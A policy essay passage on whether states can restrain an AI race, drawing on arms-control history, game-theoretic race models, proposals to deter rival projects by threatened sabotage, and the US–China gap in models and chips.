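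Nuclear weapons are the hardest test. In June 1946 the United States offered to hand control of all dangerous nuclear work to an international authority and then give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and objected to losing its veto over punishments for violations. It was also already working on its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949. The plan failed while only one state had the weapon, when a ban might seem easiest.

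Later efforts did better at limiting the number of nuclear states. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Several countries, including Japan and Germany, could probably build a bomb but have chosen not to.

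So not every state that can build a decisive weapon does. But many of the countries that abstained had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their programs. The nonproliferation regime held back other countries after the leading powers had already armed themselves. A halt to AI would have to persuade the leading powers themselves to abstain, which the nonproliferation regime never had to do.

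The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its program, much of it under a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and foreign experts disagreed about whether to believe them. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the program's scale, and Russia admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. The case shows that a large covert project can survive for well over a decade when foreign governments have only fragments of evidence. It doesn't prove that inspections would fail, because the treaty had no inspectors.

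### Why states refuse inspections

States often refuse inspections that could ease fears of cheating on arms agreements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they refuse because inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying. For example, someone checking a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

They model two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. In simplified form, leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal deters cheating if

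[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects a program that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves both sides, which is also the most the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the value of having the weapon compared with getting caught and punished, and k is the cost of the program. The left side is the reward a cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

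Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 2 percent a month, S is 10 and k is 0.2. The monitor then needs about a 27 percent chance of detection each month if the weapon is worth 150, and 57 percent if it is worth 300. A more decisive weapon therefore requires more intrusive inspections.

This gives a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, beyond which the monitor learns so much that it would rather attack or arm itself than keep the deal. No agreement is possible if the minimum exceeds the maximum. If openness carried no military risk, Coe and Vaynman find that some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. Both sides would save the cost of an arms race, and the monitor could respond to a breach at least as well as it could without a deal.

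"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" argues that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to verify compliance can also expose a state's military weaknesses. The paper tests this idea on three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Only inspectors could check compliance, and Britain feared they would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

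Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Better inspection methods can resolve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, then realized it could not accept this at home. The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory's exit that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Political change also mattered, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and his government no longer believed inspections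 would endanger Soviet security. Vaynman has since argued in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that domestic changes such as a new leader can make arms control possible.

### Two recent failures

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits for one year, without verification, but the United States had not responded when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

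Cheating did not end the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in inspections in 2023 but mostly complied with the limits for the three years until the treaty expired. *After New START* (2026) reports that American officials believed Russia stayed below the limits until the end, although a US compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found that it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Russia probably complied because it gained little from a few extra warheads and expected the Americans to match any large increase.

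The US government wanted a new nuclear arms agreement that included China. Negotiations have not begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals.

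The Iran deal also lost political support before its inspections failed. Iran agreed in 2015 to limit uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year and later enriched uranium almost to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit sites under Iran-US deal* that Iran has kept inspectors away from the enrichment sites where it probably stores its highly enriched uranium since that war.

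A June 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran required Iran to at least dilute that uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Within days the two sides disagreed about inspections. Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that the head of the UN's nuclear agency said the deal gave his staff access, while an Iranian deputy minister said his government had no plans to allow it. In November inspectors were still visiting only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Iran cited security concerns and an American reward for information about its nuclear program, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

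Iran's refusal fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, since a government that has just been attacked has good reason to hide the location of its remaining uranium. The two earlier breakdowns fit it less well, because in each case the agreed inspections had worked for years before a government decided that the agreement no longer served it. An AI regime would face the same danger even with perfect verification.

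### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI requires large data centers, which are hard to hide, as battleships were in the 1920s. Rival states can use satellites to see them being built, and can count many of the chips. Frontier AI also resembles nuclear technology in that it depends on a small number of suppliers, in this case of chips. Controls on a few materials and machines have slowed many nuclear programs.

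A data center's purpose is harder to see than a battleship's because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Interwar aviation is therefore a closer precedent for AI than battleships are. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms limits are especially difficult when inspectors can't easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy, both of which are true of AI.

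Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made cheating easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles and aircraft with engines, but that this would have ruined their economies. Governments face a milder version of this choice with AI. They could verify a ban on all very large data centers more easily than a ban on certain training runs, but they would give up much more.

AI is also more commercially valuable than most technologies that people abandoned. Maas observes that restraint was easier when a project needed many years of investment before it produced anything profitable. AI companies sell each model while they build the next. The ozone treaty relied on a good substitute, but none is available for a technology whose main attraction is that it could do almost any job.

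Inspections might also expose secrets. A data center can hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and military work, so an inspector could learn how to catch up with the leader. METR encountered a mild form of this problem when Anthropic redacted evidence that might help competitors. One remedy, suggested by the 1987 missile treaty, is a device that confirms one fact without revealing the rest, though rival governments would still have to trust it.

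History gives less reason to think governments can control software than any other part of AI. A thief can copy a trained model without removing the original, and an idea for a better algorithm doesn't require a factory. Mechanize's founders cite the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years as the software spread online. Secrecy can slow the spread of ideas, but it can also attract attention. American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission during the Second World War, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

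Limits also tend to redirect competition. After the great powers restricted battleships in 1922, they built more cruisers. After the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, they put more warheads on each missile. A cap on compute would likewise encourage developers to get more out of each chip, which would offset part of the slowdown.

States have sometimes given up a weapon because they did not trust it. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, his advisers doubted that the weapons would be reliable in battle and worried that poorer countries would copy them. Grace argues similarly that nobody has an economic reason to build an AI that they expect to destroy them, although they might build one by mistake. Fear of being destroyed by AI would be a stronger reason for restraint than any that the treaties above gave their members,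 but only for leaders who felt it.

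## Why nations race, and when each would rather hold back

A government would rather hold back if it sees enough danger in AI. How much is enough depends on what it expects from winning and losing the race, and on what it thinks its rival will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, can make this more precise.

### The same two states in three games

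*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, describes two states, A and B, that can each pause or race toward superintelligence. The scores used here are only illustrative. If both states pause, nothing changes and each scores 0. If one wins the race and keeps control of its AI, it scores 10 and its rival scores −10. If the winner loses control, both score −90. When both race, each has an even chance of winning.

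Suppose both governments put the chance of losing control at 2 percent. A state that races alone can expect 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8 points, while the state that pauses can expect −11.6. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving each state with −1.8. A's score comes first in each cell.

| Chance of catastrophe 2% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −11.6, 8 |
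| A races | 8, −11.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (8 rather than 0) or races (−1.8 rather than −11.6). The same is true for B, so both race, although each would prefer that both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to pause don't help, because each state would break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

Now suppose both governments think the chance of losing control is 20 percent.

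| Chance of catastrophe 20% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A state now loses 10 points by racing alone, so it will pause if it expects its rival to pause. But it will race if it expects its rival to race, since −18 is better than −26. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who settle for rabbits if they doubt each other. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. So states may race even when they expect winning to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* describes a similar result for companies, which race toward artificial general intelligence if the market is large enough, even though reaching it has negative expected value.

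In the third game, winning the race would probably be a disaster. The chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if one state races. It rises to 90 percent if both do, because they hurry and either could lose control.

| Chance of catastrophe 80% or 90% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −74, −70 |
| A races | −70, −74 | −81, −81 |

Each state is now better off pausing, whatever the other does. Even a state certain its rival will race would rather lose than add to the danger.

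In the LessWrong essay's basic model, a state should stay out of the race only if catastrophe is certain, because only the winner's AI can do damage. The essay notes that this changes if a loser's AI is dangerous too. Using the scores above, suppose one racer creates a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. A second state should then stay out if joining would raise that chance above about 29 percent.

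### The beliefs that change the game

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe passes W / (W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from catastrophe. This threshold is 50 percent for a leader who values winning as much as they fear catastrophe, 10 percent if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. One reader of the essay pointed out that some leaders might value winning very highly because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

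Fear of losing raises the trust that restraint requires, but it does not change the threshold. In the 20 percent game, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 44 percent likely to pause. If losing were as bad as catastrophe, A would need to be 80 percent sure. Fear of catastrophe lowers the trust required. With the original scores, the required confidence falls from 81 percent when the risk is 12 percent to 11 percent when the risk is 50 percent.

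States also differ in how close they are to transformative AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard who each choose between taking full precautions and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Its formulas give two thresholds for the harm from a catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. When the states are evenly matched, the prize is winner-take-all and technological uncertainty is low, both race if the harm is below about 1.6 and both take full precautions if it is above about 8.9. In between, they face a stag hunt, in which each does best to take precautions if the other does and to race if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because skipping precautions is then less likely to decide who wins.

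A large gap between the states can produce what Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The leader is confident enough to slow down, but the laggard races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up. Restraint can therefore fail even when it makes sense for the leader.

Roussel and colleagues call full precautions a "moratorium", but in their model a state that takes them can still win, so their results apply better to pacing than to a complete halt. They think there is little room for a moratorium now, but that growing concern among experts, voters and governments is creating more room. Their evidence is mainly open letters, polls and new safety institutes, which do not show how much a government would give up to reduce the danger.

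### "Racing to the Precipice"

Most races offer more than two choices, because a developer can take more or less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this choice as follows:

- Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
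- The team with the highest score, x − s, wins and builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e measures enmity. Disaster is worth 0 to all. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone.

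In a race between two bitter enemies (e = 1), one team has a capability of 1.2 and the other 0.9, where µ is 2. If each team knows only its own capability, x, its best safety level is x / (1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. The stronger team therefore chooses 0.6 and the weaker one 0.45. The stronger team wins because its capability minus its safety level is 0.6, compared with 0.45 for the weaker team, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

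Suppose the teams can now see each other's capabilities. If the stronger team stayed at 0.6, the weaker one could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. The weaker team would then have almost a 30 percent chance of success, compared with a payoff of nothing if the stronger team wins. To remove that incentive, the stronger team must cut its safety to 0.3, which is its lead divided by the enmity, e. This raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent. If enmity were only 0.5, the stronger team could stay at 0.6, because the weaker team would gain something from its success.

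Information has the opposite effect when the teams' capabilities are far apart. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the stronger team would choose a safety level of 0.9 if it didn't know its rival's capability and full safety if it did.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster for two teams:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, it is 1 − µ/(2e), or zero when µ is at least 2e.
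- If each team knows only its own, it is 1 − 2µ/[3(1 + e)] when µ is below 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3µ²) otherwise.
- If everyone knows everything, it is 1 − µ/(3e) when µ is below e. Otherwise one adds (µ − e)³/(3eµ²) to that figure.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
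| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead has less reason to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the race is close, however strong the teams are. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the zero in the second row rises to 60 percent.

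People in experiments also take risks when they fear falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress but added to a risk that was capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk only partly explained these choices. Early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind also contributed. But participants who chose unsafe development put only themselves at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm the cautious side.

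No team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can decline to build AI, so we can learn more from the model about how carefully teams would build AI than about whether they could agree to stop.

### When more information makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, a state that leads by d points wins with probability 1 / [1 + exp(−m × d)], where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 62 percent when m is 5 and over 99 percent when m is 50.

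When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains little. Public information then makes the race safer than private information does, because laggards who learn that they are far behind stop gambling, and close rivals have less reason to start. When decisiveness is high and the states are bitter rivals, public information makes the race more dangerous, as in the 2013 model. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, the switch occurs at m = 6. The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster, because each state then benefits less from its own caution.

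Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile production, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information might have prevented much of this buildup. In 1957, however, information sped up the race, when the public launch of the Sputnik satellite showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind. These cases show how the mechanism could work but hardly test it, because the paper uses cases chosen as illustrations.

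The decisiveness of a lead can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 American officials could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and they spent heavily to finish sooner. If recursive self-improvement made a lead of a few weeks decisive, openness about capabilities would be safest early in an AI race and most dangerous near the end.

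### The argument that a race defeats itself

People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant this assumption, and also that governments are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

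If an American project were about to cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack the project first, and might hope to keep the conflict limited. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no Chinese rival to outrun. It could try to keep the project secret, but data centers of that size are hard to hide. China might also hold back from attacking if it still hoped to win the race, but then the race would be very close, with no time to spare for safety. If better security stopped China from stealing the work, American racing would no longer help China, but China would have more reason to use force.

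A race could also end in loss of control. To give one nation a decisive advantage before rivals catch up or intervene, AI would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to learn how to control it. An AI that could defeat any army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of.

If the United States avoided war and kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well. That might end American democracy, even if defending democracy was the reason given for racing.

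Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States abstains. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But if a verified agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, abstaining would be safer, so the agreement would not need to be perfect.

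Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that when one state races, its opponents become more likely to race too. A government that speeds up as a precaution may therefore push a rival into racing when it would otherwise have held back.

The best objection is that a government may not believe in these dangers. It may trust its engineers to keep control, or think that its rival would never risk an attack. An authoritarian government may also see concentrated power as an advantage. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability of losing control, so their argument gives a leader who thinks that probability is near zero little reason to hold back.

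Suppose A has such a leader and puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent, while B puts it at 20 percent. A races whatever B does. B would pause if A did, but A's racing leaves B with an expected payoff of −18 if it races and −26 if it pauses, so B races too. Katzke and Futerman could answer that even a confident state should fear an attack by its rival. That is a good answer if the rival believes superintelligence would be decisive, but a rival that doubts this has little reason to attack.

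They also expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work, because only the project would need the largest data centers and nothing in the economy would yet depend on the project. This now looks like the weakest part of their case, because companies sell their most advanced models and use the same models for further research.

### Why two willing states may still fail to agree

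In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei also preferred a mutual slowdown but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

This is a commitment problem, because each side would benefit from a promise of restraint but neither can bind itself to keep it. No court can force a great power to honor a treaty, and its next government may think AI is less dangerous. Most arms agreements survive partly because a cheated state can resume building weapons. With AI, the cheater may have an advantage too large for anyone to challenge by the time the other state resumes development.

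Katzke and Futerman distinguish two remedies, commitment devices and verification. A commitment device changes the payoffs so that breaking a promise no longer makes sense, for example by damaging the reputation of a leader who breaks it. They doubt that any such penalty could be large enough when a state's survival is at stake. Verification lets each state see whether the other is complying, without changing the payoffs. That can be enough in a stag hunt, where neither state wants to defect first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state wants to defect even if the other complies, so verification helps only if the other state can respond before the cheater wins.

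*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why the speed of that response matters. In its model, two companies advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a company that stops knows its rival will follow. If each finds out only after a delay, each may expect the other to keep going, and the race can continue until disaster.

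Distrust can also make both companies race until disaster, if each thinks the other is probably a fanatic that will never stop. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or never. Faster detection can then make things worse, because each company prefers to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. If detection is faster still, an early stop becomes stable again.

In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Companies that care only about profit always race if the risk is low, pace themselves if it is high, and may do either if it is moderate. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but does not rule out a race. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

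In "Racing to the Precipice", information increased the danger because each team chooses its safety level once, and learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to hurry. Information helps here because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other, so each can reward the other's restraint with its own. Governments that want pacing would therefore need to know about models that companies use internally as well as those they release.

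A leader can also give a laggard a reason to hold back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can sustain the pact without outside enforcement if they keep gaining from it, but it may fail when the rewards of technological dominance are large.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

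Without a treaty, a state could also discourage its rival from racing. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any AI project that endangered its survival. Sabotage might begin with cyberattacks. Barnett and Scher describe further steps, such as corrupting models and destroying data centers or chip supply chains. They cite the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program as a precedent.

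This threat could restrain even a government that is confident of controlling its AI, which an appeal to shared danger could not. In the 2 percent game, a state that races alone expects 8 points. Suppose sabotage would leave it with −12 instead. It would then rather pause with its rival if the chance of detection and successful sabotage were above 40 percent, even if neither government became more afraid of AI.

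Critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI improves in small steps, so any line would be vague, and a state might cross it by accident or keep testing how far it can go. Drexler also saw this gradual improvement as an obstacle to a ban.

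Detecting a rival's progress may be harder still. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that the proposal underestimates this difficulty. Satellites can find a data center but can't show how capable its models are, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is uncertain even though it draws on the company's internal data.

Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. For this reason, *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether the threat is credible. An attacker can destroy chips, but the researchers may keep copies of their models and start again elsewhere. If cyberattacks stopped working, a state might have to choose between accepting its rival's lead and firing missiles at a nuclear power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence would then become unstable.

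Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that threatening sabotage would be self-defense, not coercion. In their view, no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its AI lead into permanent dominance, so states would make such threats whether or not anyone designed a system around them. They expect norms about acceptable projects to adapt over time. The original proposal also recommends that states communicate in advance how they would escalate, build data centers away from cities, and make the centers more transparent.

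These replies answer the doubts about credibility better than those about detection. A desperate government might well attack, but it could attack too early after a false alarm, or too late after missing the real breakthrough. If states opened their data centers to reduce this danger, they would be accepting much of the inspection that a treaty requires.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would help by making losing less disastrous. In the 20 percent game, halving the penalty for losing from 10 points to 5 would lower the confidence each state needs in its rival from 44 to 38 percent.

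## The United States and China: how close the race is and what they have agreed

The danger of a race depends on how close the rivals are and whether they have the same goal. In late 2026 Chinese developers are a few months behind American ones and have much less compute. The Chinese government talks more about using AI in factories and hospitals than about superintelligence. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times during the year and began a dialogue on AI's risks, but they have not agreed to limit how fast or how far anyone develops AI.

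### How many months Chinese models trail

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison ends in December 2025.

The nearest figure for the gap between the United States and China in 2026 compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first months of the year. This is a reasonable proxy for the national gap because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. It may overstate the gap slightly, because some Chinese companies keep their best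 models closed.

The shorter delay may reflect faster American progress rather than China catching up. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points on the index. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. American developers now seem to cover the same distance in about four. The comparison is rough because the averages come from different periods, but it fits METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled.

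By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). That percentage is based on scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 had 1,464, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the AI talks.

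Chatbot Arena rates models much as chess federations rate players. A 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Expressing the lead as a percentage of the score is misleading because the scale has no natural zero. If the website added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would fall to 1.6 percent even though no model had changed.

Some differences between models are also hard to see in short conversations but show up in harder work. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, the gap between them and American models was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

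The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, is better evidence that the gap is small. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Developers tend to publish the benchmarks that suit them, and K3 still failed to beat Fable 5 on most of these, but Fable 5 was only five weeks old at the time.

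Four to seven months is a fair estimate of the gap between released models. It doesn't cover the models that companies use internally before release. If automated research is speeding up the leaders, the effect would appear in those models first.

### Chips, factories and money

The gap in compute is much wider. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. That would give the United States about three quarters of the two countries' total.

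Harithas used shipment data and projections from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Chinese figure consists of 2.7 million chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with American rules and 1.9 million made by Huawei. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. It is also a forecast that probably overestimated sales of Nvidia's H20, which both governments obstructed during 2025. A count of chips understates the American advantage because the American chips are faster.

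*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) instead added up the performance of known clusters. The United States had about 75 percent of that total and China 15 percent, although the survey covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. No equally thorough count exists for late 2026.

Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had supplied at least 90 percent. Chan also said that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026 and that Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. By Huawei's specifications, each of its chips does about half as much low-precision arithmetic as an H100, so its full target would equal roughly 380,000 H100s. The 2026 figures are targets that Chinese factories may miss.

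The main obstacle is manufacturing. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Chinese factories cannot buy them. Instead, the factories print each layer in several passes with older machines, which spoils more chips and raises the cost. They hope to increase production of advanced wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

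Chinese companies also have less money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest a little over $53 billion over three years.

Harithas argues that a country's total number of chips matters less than how many it can concentrate in one place. When he wrote, the largest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips. He thought that if China gave one developer a large share of its national supply, it could match those clusters and possibly keep up as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. A country with a quarter of the chips can therefore be a close rival in building a single model, though it would have fewer left for experiments and serving customers.

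### Whether both countries want the same thing

American leaders describe AI as a contest with one winner. In September, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). After meeting Xi later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

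The Chinese government's plans are mostly about putting AI to use. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that raises productivity across the economy, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services. Robotics is a priority in the latest five-year plan, and one company, Unitree, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

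Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which helps them spread quickly. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, processes about three times as much text with Chinese models as with American ones, according to Huxiu. A year earlier, American models had 76 percent of the traffic. OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price, and most users of American models go directly to the companies that make them, so these figures are evidence of Chinese models' popularity with developers rather than of China's share of all AI use.

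Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used such differences to criticize the idea of a race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence that China was trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world, and that the story came mainly from Americans. He thought the story was dangerous because companies could use it to argue against regulation, and because it could become true if Beijing came to believe that Washington was seeking a decisive advantage.

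Some Chinese developers have the ambition that Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted their government had. Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence. A Chinese company can pursue this aim even if the government does not share it. China is also running what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program" to become self-sufficient in chips, and those chips could train a superintelligence as well as run factories.

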